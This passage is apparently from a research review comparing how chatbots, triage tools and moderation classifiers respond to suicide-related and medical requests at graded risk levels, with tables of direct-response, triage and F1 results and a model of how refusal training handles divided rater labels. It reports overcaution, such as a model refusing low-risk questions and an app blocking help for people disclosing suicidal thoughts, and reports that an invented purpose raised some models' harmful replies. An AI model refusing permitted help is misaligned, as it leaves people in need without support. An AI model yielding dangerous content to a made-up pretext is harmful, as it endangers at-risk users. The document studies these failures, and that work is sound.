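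| Model | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 89 | 61.9 | 33.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 93 | 68.7 | 78.8 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 92.4 | 66.1 | 56.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.8 | 54.8 | 15.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5 | 64.6 | 12.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 63 | 68.6 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Ash | 5.3 | 26.6 | 18.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

GPT-5 became steadily less direct as the risk rose, so on average it distinguished the intermediate levels. GPT-5.1 did not follow this pattern and was more direct at the high level than at the medium level. DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi answered fewer very-low-risk questions than low-risk ones.

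Ash gave the fewest direct responses overall. It answered only 5% of the time even when asked for information that poses little danger, such as national suicide statistics. According to the paper, this could reflect indiscriminate avoidance, and directness alone is not a measure of safety.

The same models performed almost identically on clear-cut cases, so those cases did not show where each model's cut-off was. On SimpleSafetyTests, a benchmark of plainly unsafe requests, all six general-purpose models responded safely in every one of 2,000 runs on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. But their rates of direct response to the high-risk RAND questions ranged from 0% to 79%.

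Cantor and colleagues tested five models in March 2026, each through its consumer app and through its API (application programming interface), which developers use to build a model into their own products. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, classified the 30,000 responses and agreed with human coders on 96.3% of a sample of 300. Averaging the study's question-by-question results gives these percentages of direct responses, with the API figure first and the app figure second.

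| Model | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 79 / 74 | 61 / 41 | 0 / 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 / 86 | 95 / 61 | 48 / 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81 / 89 | 65 / 85 | 16 / 14 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80 / 48 | 99 / 18 | 43 / 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 / 58 | 80 / 38 | 17 / 0 |
| All five | 87 / 71 | 80 / 48 | 25 / 5 |

Almost all responses to low- and very-low-risk questions were direct. Taken together, the five models responded less directly at each step from low to very high risk, and directness fell more steeply in the apps. The 2025 finding that chatbots do not distinguish the intermediate levels therefore doesn't hold for these newer models as a group.

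The 2025 finding that models reliably refuse the highest-risk questions has also weakened. Claude refused every very-high-risk question in its app, but through the API it answered three of the six at least 90% of the time. Those three are worded as factual questions. The other three ask outright how to make an attempt succeed, and no system answered any of them more than 3% of the time. The clinicians put all six at the same risk level, so the models seem to have responded more to a stated purpose than to how dangerous the answer would be.

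The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the two studies' results differ sharply for the one model they both tested, Gemini 3 Flash. Both used the API without standing instructions. When asked which state has the highest suicide rate, the model answered directly 4% of the time in *Beyond Simulations* and every time in the study by Cantor and colleagues. For the medium band as a whole, the rates were 13% and 81%. The studies used different judges, and Google may have changed the model between the tests, but neither study can show which explains the difference.

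### What an average of 60% means

GPT-5's 61.9% at the medium level could arise in two ways. The model might answer every medium-risk question about six times in ten, so that whether a user gets an answer depends on chance. Or it might always answer some of the questions and never answer the others.

The results for individual questions are closer to the second description. GPT-5's direct-response rates on the ten medium-risk questions were 0, 0, 16, 57, 78, 80, 90, 98, 100 and 100%. If a question has a direct-response rate of p, two separate runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages 16% across these ten questions. The average would have been 47% if GPT-5 had answered every question directly at the mean rate of 61.9%.

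Some real inconsistency remains, and it appears where a noisy cut-off would produce it. The chance that two runs disagree is zero at the very low level, 13% at low, 16% at medium, 29% at high and zero again at very high. GPT-5 was therefore least consistent on the high-risk questions, where it was moving from mostly answering to mostly refusing, and a test of only the medium band would have missed this.

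The newer models were more consistent. Cantor and colleagues report results for 100 combinations of a medium-risk question, a model and a means of access. In 88 of them, the model answered either at least 90% of the time or at most 10% of the time.

Much of the variation between questions arises because the medium band mixes two kinds of request. Two of its ten questions ask for advice about suicidal thoughts, and the other eight ask about suicide methods or ways of obtaining them. DeepSeek answered the two requests for advice 75% and 81% of the time and never answered the other eight. Gemini did much the same in *Beyond Simulations*, and so did Ash. A model that always offered advice to people with suicidal thoughts and never gave facts about methods would score 20% on the medium band, which would make it look hesitant even though it was applying a consistent and fairly sensible rule.

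Systems can also respond differently to the same question even when each is consistent, so a user who tried only one would see little inconsistency. Claude directly answered one statistical question in the medium band 98% of the time through the API and never in its app. Grok never directly answered it in either setting, while Gemini did so 33% of the time through the API and 98% of the time in its app.

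### When a direct answer is a mistake

The clinicians rated how much harm a direct answer could do, but didn't say what the chatbot should reply. The right reply is fairly obvious at the ends of the scale but not in the middle, so a direct-response rate of 60% there can't be marked right or wrong. The finding that chatbots aligned with clinicians at the extremes but not in the middle partly reflects this lack of an expected answer for the middle.

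In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), McBain suggested that chatbots might answer questions up to medium risk for children and up to high risk for adults, but should never answer very-high-risk ones. He thought it more important that experts agree on a process for deciding. By his tentative standard, the 38% of GPT-5's medium-risk responses that weren't direct would be mistakes. DeepSeek's refusals of medium-risk questions would be mistakes too, even though they look cautious.

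The case for answering is strongest when the person asking discloses their own emotional state. McBain told the Harvard Gazette that models shouldn't penalise people for doing so. If someone says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, he would want the chatbot to acknowledge how hard that sounds, suggest a mental health professional and give a hotline number. Cantor and colleagues also regard a direct response to such a request as clinically appropriate. Yet Grok's consumer app never responded directly in 100 attempts, while the same model always did through the API. The app's safeguards seem to have blocked help that the model would have given.

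The coding also doesn't separate partial answers from full ones. The judge's instructions in *Beyond Simulations* include an example of a direct response that names a broad category, declines to be more specific and refers the person for help, which is close to the limited help described in the previous section. Cantor and colleagues found that 67.5% of the direct responses to high- and very-high-risk questions included a referral to a crisis service or professional. A referral doesn't cancel the harm of a dangerous fact, but these responses are clearly not all alike, and a test with two outcomes can't show whether a model already uses a graded response policy.

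A single message leaves out context that might change the right reply. McBain gave the example of a user who discloses suicidal thoughts and then asks a series of questions about a method. One of those questions is only medium risk by itself, but he thinks the sequence should trigger a different response. Answering that question could be reasonable if the user had not disclosed suicidal thoughts, but giving the same answer after the disclosure could be a serious mistake.

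A stated purpose can have a large effect on how often models give harmful replies, too. *Beyond Simulations* also used prompts written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, and followed each with a message saying that the answer was for a presentation, which is an ordinary reason to ask but easy to invent. On suicide and self-harm, the share of replies judged harmful rose from 13% to 58% for Kimi K2 but fell from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2.

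Few studies measure the quality of the reply. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026) cites research in which only 4% of chatbot responses to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content. Judd and Vaz had clinicians help develop and apply an assessment designed for language models, which they say is rare. They found that OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of risk increased, which a count of direct responses would not show. In *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration*, a pilot study of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Keskin, Park and Bozkurt (2026) similarly distinguish detecting suicidal language from adjusting the reply to the level of risk.

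### A triage test with the opposite result

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health service that OpenAI offers within ChatGPT. The service did best on medical cases of intermediate urgency and worst on the least and most urgent ones, the reverse of the pattern in the 2025 suicide study.

Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, making 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether the message included an anchoring statement (a remark that could bias the judgement of urgency). This gave 16 variants of each vignette, or 960 responses in all. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters,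 from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The results below are for the half of the vignettes that had a single correct answer.

| Correct level | Scenarios | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
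| D: emergency department now | 2 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Random error alone would have made ChatGPT Health more accurate at the ends of the scale, so its results look more like those of a rater who pulls cases towards the centre. A peer reviewer suggested that this pattern was to be expected because extreme cases are rare in the data used to train models. Ramaswamy and colleagues described central tendency as a dominant failure mode and accepted the reviewer's explanation as plausible, but did not test it.

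The evidence for this pull is weak for emergencies, because all the emergencies in the table come from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma scenario accounts for 28 of the 33 responses that were too low. During peer review the researchers added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 variants of these cases to the emergency department. With them included, it got 83% of emergency responses right, better than its 77% at level C. The added cases are textbook emergencies and therefore easier, but the result depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers choose. One reviewer concluded that the model handles emergencies better than the paper first suggested.

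For level A cases, the lowest on the scale, ChatGPT Health correctly recommended staying at home in 66% of responses when it had measurements but only 5% when it didn't. The system may have a specific tendency to avoid recommending that patients stay at home, rather than the general caution that is understandable when nobody has examined a patient with a worrying symptom. General caution would also have led it to recommend more urgent care for level B cases, which it almost never did.

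For the other half of the vignettes, either of two neighbouring levels counted as correct. In 24 of these, the two levels were C and D, and ChatGPT Health scored 99.5%. That score is weak evidence that it can judge urgency, because a system that always answered C would have scored 100%.

In these borderline cases, 13.3% of responses shifted when the prompt included an anchoring statement, compared with 3.3% without one. In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the statement had no statistically significant effect on under-triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that borderline cases are more susceptible because the model is already uncertain about them. Context therefore changed decisions most easily near a boundary between levels, even in the part of the scale where ChatGPT Health scored best.

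#### Crisis notices

Seven scenarios in the study involved suicidal thoughts. The researchers recorded whether ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis notice, a product feature separate from the triage letter. The notice appeared in only 41 of 224 conversations. It appeared in 16 of 96 conversations for scenarios that the researchers classed as active suicidal thoughts with an identified method, and in 23 of 96 for those classed as active thoughts without a method.

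The results show that the notice was unreliable, but they can't establish that naming a method made it less likely to appear. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* interprets patterns of this kind, in which a safeguard seems to work less well as risk rises, as failures to recognise risk, but each of the two counts here comes from a single scenario. In one, the notice appeared in all 16 variants without measurements and in none of the 16 with them. In the other, it appeared in all 16 variants with measurements and in 7 of the 16 without. It never appeared in four of the seven scenarios.

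ChatGPT Health's triage letters were much more reliable than its notices. In the clear psychiatric cases, one of which involved passive thoughts of death, it recommended too little urgency in only 1 of 64 responses. A product can therefore rate the urgency of a person's case correctly and still fail to display the notice intended for them.

### How the answer format changes the result

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reported failure rate for emergencies depends heavily on the form of the answer and on how answers in prose are converted into one of the four letters. The original instructions told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question, which a real patient could answer.

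Their first experiment used 17 scenarios they wrote themselves. In an asthma emergency, they changed only the answer format and ran each model 25 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it all 25 times when it answered in its own words. With the same change, GPT-5.2 went from 4 correct answers to 25, and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper presented results like these as evidence that natural conversation corrects triage errors.

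Fraile Navarro and colleagues now acknowledge that the second experiment doesn't support that claim in general. They ran one version of each of the 60 original vignettes on six models. They also rewrote the vignettes in a patient's language without changing the facts, and a clinician checked the rewrites. The table shows overall accuracy and how often the models under-triaged the four vignettes with an unambiguous emergency label.

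| Wording and form of answer | Accuracy | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's language, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Here, asking for a letter reduced the number of missed emergencies, so the effect of the format can go in either direction. When the models had to give a letter, they did slightly better on cases rewritten in the patient's language. This counts against a suggestion Ramaswamy and colleagues made during peer review, that their error rates were probably a lower bound because real patients would describe their symptoms less clearly. However, the rewrites kept every fact, so they were tidier than many real messages.

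The free-text answers that counted as missed emergencies were less alarming than the 50% figure makes them seem. Two language models had to convert each answer into a letter, and every miss became a C. When the diabetic emergency was presented without measurements, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no letter for that plan. Across all the free-text answers, 60% made escalation depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question.

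It is also debatable whether C was wrong. The original study held that the asthma scenario required the emergency department, but the clinician who audited the scoring disagreed. The auditor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, though many of these came from deliberately difficult cases and one clinician's judgment isn't conclusive. On the 15 most contested answers, the auditor's choice of urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range only six times, so some of what the benchmark counts as model error is disagreement between clinicians.

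In their reply, Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region, and they ran only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. In the original data, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies on those same variants. The models also generated a new response for each format, so the comparison can't fully separate changes in their advice from changes in how it was scored. Still, the emergency failure rate ranged from 17% to 50% on the same four vignettes, which makes it a poor basis for a general claim about how models handle extreme cases.

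Instructions may also help. In a single run, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how soon someone needed to be seen. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, compared with 74.2% in the earlier free-text test. The previous section described evidence that instructions mostly move a model's cut-off. Defining the task better may do more than that, but this result needs to be repeated.

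### Why the task matters more than the subject

The suicide and triage experiments differ in both subject and task, so either could explain their conflicting results. A study by Lauderdale and colleagues, described in a review by Elbarbary and colleagues, helps separate the effects of subject and task because it had models rate veterans' suicide risk. It compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini with mental health professionals who used the Veterans Health Administration's risk table. The models underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute ones, so their errors were at the extremes, as in the triage test, even though the subject was suicide. Elbarbary and colleagues nevertheless group this study with the RAND results as evidence that chatbots do well at the extremes and fail in the middle.

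The pattern seems to depend mainly on the model's task. When a model rates cases on a scale, it may pull extreme cases towards the centre, which makes it look most accurate on intermediate ones. This evidence comes from a few scenarios and some older models, and the triage results are weak at the emergency end. When a model decides whether to answer a question, its behaviour varies most near its cut-off, which was in the high-risk band for GPT-5 and is elsewhere for other models and apps. Much of the apparent inconsistency at medium risk arises because that band includes both pleas for help and questions about methods.

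A safeguard that rates the risk before choosing a response could fail in two ways. If it rates an emergency as moderate, the person will get the wrong response even if the policy for each risk level is perfect. If two similar messages fall on opposite sides of a boundary between levels, one person may get much more help than the other.

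## Studies of how well classifiers recognise middle levels of risk

A safeguard can match its response to the level of risk only if some part of the system can tell the levels apart. Developers built moderation classifiers for the simpler job of flagging text that breaks a policy. Krishnan and colleagues tested how well these classifiers could grade suicide risk, and compared them with general-purpose language models whose instructions included a psychiatrist's definition of each level.

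The test used 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. A psychiatrist sorted them into the four levels described earlier, which the study calls "indicator" (no personal sign of risk, 127 posts), "ideation" (hopelessness or passive thoughts of death, 54), "behavior" (considering methods or having access to means, 123) and "attempt" (212). OpenAI's moderation classifier returns scores, so the researchers picked three cut-offs by eye to convert them into levels. Better cut-offs might improve the classifier's results.

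They scored each method partly by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV ÷ (sensitivity + PPV)

F1 is 1 when a method finds every case without a false alarm, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each level, so the 54 ideation posts count as much as the 212 attempt posts. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It weights each error by the square of the number of levels between the two labels, so mistaking the lowest of four levels for the highest counts nine times as much as mistaking it for the next level up.

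The moderation classifier reached an F1 of 0.860 when it only had to separate the lower two levels from the upper two. Flagging every post would already score 0.787, because about 65% of the posts belong to the upper two levels. On all four levels, the classifier's macro F1 was 0.395 and its weighted kappa was 0.604. The best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached a macro F1 of 0.562 and a weighted kappa of 0.696.

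The table gives the F1 for each level. A few of the values follow from the published averages.

| Level | Posts | Random guessing | OpenAI's moderation classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 127 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Ideation | 54 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Behavior | 123 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Attempt | 212 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The moderation classifier did barely better than guessing in the middle of the scale. It put 69 of the 123 behavior posts and 21 of the 54 ideation posts at the attempt level. A product that relied on it would treat many people with passive thoughts of death as emergencies. Haiku chose the right level for 59% of posts and came within one level for 89%.

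### Why passive ideation scored lowest

Ideation was the hardest level for every method to recognise. The moderation classifier and the prompted models scored between 0.154 and 0.324 on it. Two simpler models trained on word frequencies in the posts never assigned that level and scored zero.

Some of this gap arises because F1 depends on how common each level is. Suppose a method recognises half the posts at a given level and wrongly assigns 15% of all other posts to it. Its F1 is 0.51 for a level with 123 posts, as for behavior, but 0.36 for a level with 54, as for ideation, because positive predictive value falls with the base rate. Haiku's scores of 0.47 and 0.32 also differ by 0.15. The results therefore don't show that Haiku is worse at recognising passive ideation than active planning. Both middle levels also have two neighbouring levels, which lowers their scores for the reason given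 in the section on theory.

The sample is also small. If a model recognises half of the 54 posts, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Krishnan and colleagues argue that text alone may not settle where general distress ends and passive ideation begins. This is plausible, but their check on the labels could hardly test it. Two other psychiatrists independently relabelled 20 of the posts, and the first psychiatrist did so again. They agreed very closely, with weighted kappas of 0.94 to 0.96 and no disagreement of more than one level, but a random sample of 20 would contain only about two ideation posts.

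One psychiatrist wrote the definitions, the models' instructions and all 516 labels. He wrote the definitions and instructions before he labelled any posts, so he couldn't fit them to the labels. Even so, a high score means that a model agrees with this psychiatrist's reading of a single post after being given his instructions on how to read it. The study has no data on what later happened to the people who wrote the posts, so it can't show which method best identifies people in danger.

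The comparison between the moderation classifier and the prompted models also can't separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of using a different system. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to run the same models without the definitions to find out how much the definitions helped.

### What larger models, reasoning and voting added

Larger models did little better on these posts. GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.509, against 0.489 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model than Haiku, scored 0.520. A majority vote among three models scored 0.542, slightly below Haiku alone.

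Asking Haiku to reason step by step before answering lowered its macro F1 from 0.562 to 0.435 and the share of posts it classified correctly from 59% to 45%. Giving it labelled examples barely changed its macro F1 but raised its weighted kappa from 0.70 to 0.77, which means its errors became smaller.

In a second test, on 405 single sentences written by a clinician, reasoning first raised Haiku's accuracy from 72.1% to 76.5% but lowered its weighted kappa from 0.878 to 0.830, so the remaining errors were larger. GPT-5.5, which reasons by default, had the highest accuracy (79.5%) and weighted kappa (0.896). Krishnan and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps models resolve ambiguity in short statements but leads them away from the definitions in long, untidy posts. This is still a guess, because the two collections differ in other ways, including who wrote the text and how many items belong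 to each level.

On the short statements, the moderation classifier was poor at separating the lower two levels from the upper two. Its F1 was 0.40 to 0.43, while flagging every statement would have scored 0.50. With an F1 that low, the classifier must have missed at least 18% of the severe statements, so over-escalation, which is Krishnan and colleagues' explanation, can't be the only cause.

### Training on graded examples

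Training may correct classifiers' weakness at middle levels of risk. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) graded the harm in chatbots' replies on 11 topics, from level 0 (safe) to level 4. GPT-4o, given no examples, had F1 scores of 0.53, 0.32, 0.38 and 0.56 for levels 1 to 4. A much smaller model they trained on graded replies scored 0.73, 0.79, 0.82 and 0.81, with no drop at the middle levels.

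This is encouraging, but the test probably overstates how well the trained model would do on real messages. Language models wrote the training and test replies to fit the definitions of the levels, which is not how real messages are written. The trained model may have learned the style of those replies as well as the severity of their content.

Yin and colleagues also checked whether the confidence of ordinary classifiers rises with severity. Llama Guard 3, a moderation classifier from Meta, gave unsafe replies an average probability of over 90% of being unsafe at every level of severity. Its confidence varied but did not rise steadily with severity. It usually ranked replies to the same request correctly, which is easier than comparing replies on different topics, but its ranking did not match their severity for 56 of the 279 requests that had several replies in the test.

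### A third label for contested content

Some developers add a label for doubtful cases instead of grading severity. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a moderation classifier from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, which labels text as safe, unsafe or "controversial". Text is controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or on the application's policy. The classifier treats controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

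The team had few examples of controversial content, so it used other models to produce the labels. It split the training data in half and trained two versions of a classifier on each half, changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples so that one version flagged more than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and texts on which the two versions disagreed were labelled controversial. A further round of training corrected some of the labels. The controversial label therefore at first marked texts near a classifier's cut-off, which may not be the ones people disagree about.

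To see whether the label helped, the team trained a version of Qwen3Guard without it. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for classifying users' requests on three public test sets, and the average for all seven the team used.

| Test set | Without the third label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
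| Average of seven | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

Neither mode beats the two-label version on average. The average improves, to 89.4, only when someone picks the better mode for each test set, which is how the team calculated its headline averages for Qwen3Guard. On chatbots' replies, strict mode alone helped slightly, averaging 83.1 against 82.2 for the two-label version.

A company that knows its own policy can reasonably pick a mode, but the comparison gives Qwen3Guard two cut-offs to choose from and the two-label version only one. A fairer test would also have adjusted the two-label version's cut-off for each test set. The team also did not score the controversial label itself, so the results don't show how often people would agree with it.

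The third label, "controversial", lets services with different policies accept the same classification. Suppose a tutoring service for children and a platform for novelists receive the same request for a scene about self-harm. The tutoring service wants to block it and the platform wants to allow it, so a classifier with only two labels would seem wrong to one of them. Both can accept "controversial", but that label gives neither company a further reason to block or allow the request. Qwen3Guard also outputs a category of harm, so a company could be strict about self-harm and lenient about politics. But the way the team built the label does not separate a request for a novel from a question by someone in danger if both fall near the cut-off.

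Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, tested classifiers under different policies on a test set with five tiers of severity. A strict policy counts everything above the lowest tier as unsafe, and a loose one counts only the top two. Even with a separate cut-off chosen for each policy, Qwen3Guard's F1 on users' requests was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one.

Part of this drop occurs because F1 falls when unsafe cases become rarer, and half of the requests are unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. The F1 of a classifier with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity under both policies would fall from 0.85 to 0.74. The rest of the drop suggests that Qwen3Guard's scores, like those of Llama Guard 3, don't rank requests by severity well enough for a change of cut-off to implement a different policy.

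Stating the policy in words may not solve this. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models altered definitions of safety, but the models mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. This seems to conflict with the good results from clinical definitions on the Reddit posts. One possible explanation is that the psychiatrist's definitions agreed with what the models had already learned. Another is that those models chose among four letters, each with its own definition, whereas "safe" and "unsafe" already have strong associations from training. Alloula and colleagues predicted that models would follow a policy more closely if the labels were neutral.

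Disagreement between classifiers carries some information. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combined the verdicts of three classifiers, including Qwen3Guard, on requests and replies that involved images. Unanimous verdicts defined the top and bottom of a five-level scale, and different patterns of disagreement defined the three levels between. When people compared pairs of items, they judged the higher-level item riskier in 80.2% of pairs at least two levels apart, but in 61.8% of pairs from neighbouring levels. They called 22.4% of the neighbouring pairs a tie and put the rest in the opposite order. Still, a scale of this kind mainly measures how likely a text is to count as unsafe rather than how bad the harm would be.

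### Noise and real disagreement among raters

Classifiers learn from human labels, and people also disagree about doubtful cases. If they disagree mostly through carelessness, more raters and better instructions would make the labels for middle levels of risk more reliable. But if they hold different views of what is harmful, averaging their labels only hides the choice between those views.

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to rate a chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations. They discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The majority rating from the remaining 104 differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. The expert alone considered 30% of all the conversations unsafe, and the majority alone considered another 4% unsafe.

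Random errors can't explain most of that gap, because they largely cancel out in a majority vote of 104 people and would not make the expert ratings so consistently stricter. The expert and public raters seem to have used different cut-offs or understood the task differently.

Individual ratings are sensitive to mistakes, because a rater who answered yes to any one of 16 questions was counted as finding the conversation unsafe. A rater who mistakenly answered yes 1% of the time on each question would mark about 15% of harmless conversations as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences between raters from error.

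Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to do this with the same ratings. They fitted a short set of rules to each rater's labels and looked for rules that the experts' labels did not follow. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions did not clearly cover these two cases. Both matter in conversations about suicide, where a clinician may want the chatbot to ask a follow-up question.

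Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between age groups and between education levels, but they didn't estimate how much of the total disagreement comes from each source. They used all 123 raters, including the 19 Aroyo and colleagues had discarded, so their analysis may overstate how often careful raters misunderstand the task.

The best evidence on the middle of the scale comes from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*. They had a language model write requests at 11 levels of harm, selected 150 with an emphasis on borderline cases, and asked 100 people to rate each one from 0 to 100. Raters disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. Some of this is unavoidable, because ratings near the ends of a scale have less room to vary. Raters were divided over, among others, a request for information on what academic studies record about incidents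 of self-harm.

Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2%, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Some of the remaining disagreement could reflect stable differences in raters' views rather than noise, because people of the same age and education can consistently disagree.

Li and colleagues found signs that raters hold consistent views of their own when they asked GPT-4.1 to predict individual ratings of new requests. Its predictions missed by about 25 points out of 100 when it saw examples of the average rating, and by about 20 points when it saw examples of the person's own ratings. At least some of the disagreement is therefore consistent from one request to the next, because pure noise would not be predictable. But part of the improvement may reflect how people use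 the scale, since someone who gives high numbers to everything is easy to predict and may still agree with others about which requests are worse.

These studies don't show what percentage of the middle band is noise. Having the same people rate the same requests again some weeks later would give a better estimate, since real differences of judgement, unlike slips, should persist. High agreement among trained raters isn't enough to estimate the noise, because training may remove mistakes but may also teach everyone to apply the same policy.

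## Studies of refusal training and borderline requests

Raters often disagree about borderline requests, but refusal training usually requires one right answer for each request. How a developer settles the disagreement may determine whether the model answers or refuses these requests at random, or applies a sharp cutoff that separates nearly identical requests.

### How developers train refusal

One of the more detailed public accounts comes from OpenAI. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, trained chat models on a simplified policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Training of this kind has four steps:

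1. The developer defines the categories of unsafe request and the response that each category should get.
2. A moderation model sorts prompts into those categories. Mu and colleagues used about 6,700 conversations, some of them harmless.
3. The model learns to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The examples may include refusals.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

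In this study, another language model graded each reply by answering narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply contained a refusal, an apology or a judgment of the user. A weighted sum of those answers was added to a separate score for helpfulness. Refusing raised the total score for some categories of request and lowered it for others. The method depends heavily on the grader's accuracy, which was about 44% for the smallest model tested and about 94% for the largest.

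Mu and colleagues' policy had three responses: comply, refuse briefly, or refuse more gently. If someone asked for methods of self-harm, the ideal reply acknowledged their emotional state and withheld the methods. The researchers also included borderline requests, such as classifying a harmful text, and labelled them as ones the model should fulfil. Their model scored 97.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human ratings. Clear rules about the boundary can evidently help, but each category of request still had only one correct type of response.

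Other training sets contain little or nothing between clearly harmful requests and ordinary ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a standard method that pairs harmful requests with refusals and ordinary instructions with helpful answers. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) use one reward for prompts that seek malicious or unsafe information and another for ordinary tasks. If a parent asks how dangerous something in a cupboard is and gives no reason, the question fits neither category.

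Test sets include borderline prompts, but their creators assign most of them to a single class. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) sorted prompts by a vote of three language models. Prompts that a majority judged safe went into the set that models should answer, and the rest went into a toxic set. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept a health prompt only if at least four of seven moderation models called it harmless, which removed about a fifth of the 39,886 candidates. A prompt that four models accepted got the same "benign" label as one that all seven accepted, while a prompt that only three accepted was removed.

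### What training does with a divided label

Suppose that a share q of raters call a request harmful, and let p be the probability that the trained model refuses it. If the training data keep every rater's label, supervised fine-tuning minimises the average error

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. When 60% of raters call the request harmful, the model learns to refuse it 60% of the time, and two runs disagree 48% of the time.

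Suppose reinforcement learning gives the model one point whenever its decision matches the label of a randomly chosen rater. If a fraction q of raters would refuse a request, refusing earns q points on average and complying earns 1 − q. The best policy is therefore to always refuse when q is above 0.5 and never refuse when it is below. At q = 0.6, for example, always refusing earns 0.60 points per answer, while refusing 60% of the time earns 0.52.

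Developers usually soften this by penalising the model for moving away from the policy it started with. If the starting policy refuses half the time and the penalty has strength β, the best refusal rate is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(2q − 1)/β)).

With β = 0.1 and q = 0.6, the model refuses in about 88% of runs. The table compares the methods.

| Raters who call the request harmful | Refusals after imitation | Refusals after reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | Refusals after reinforcement learning, β = 0.01 |
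|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 12% | 0% |
| 48% | 48% | 40% | 2% |
| 52% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 100% |

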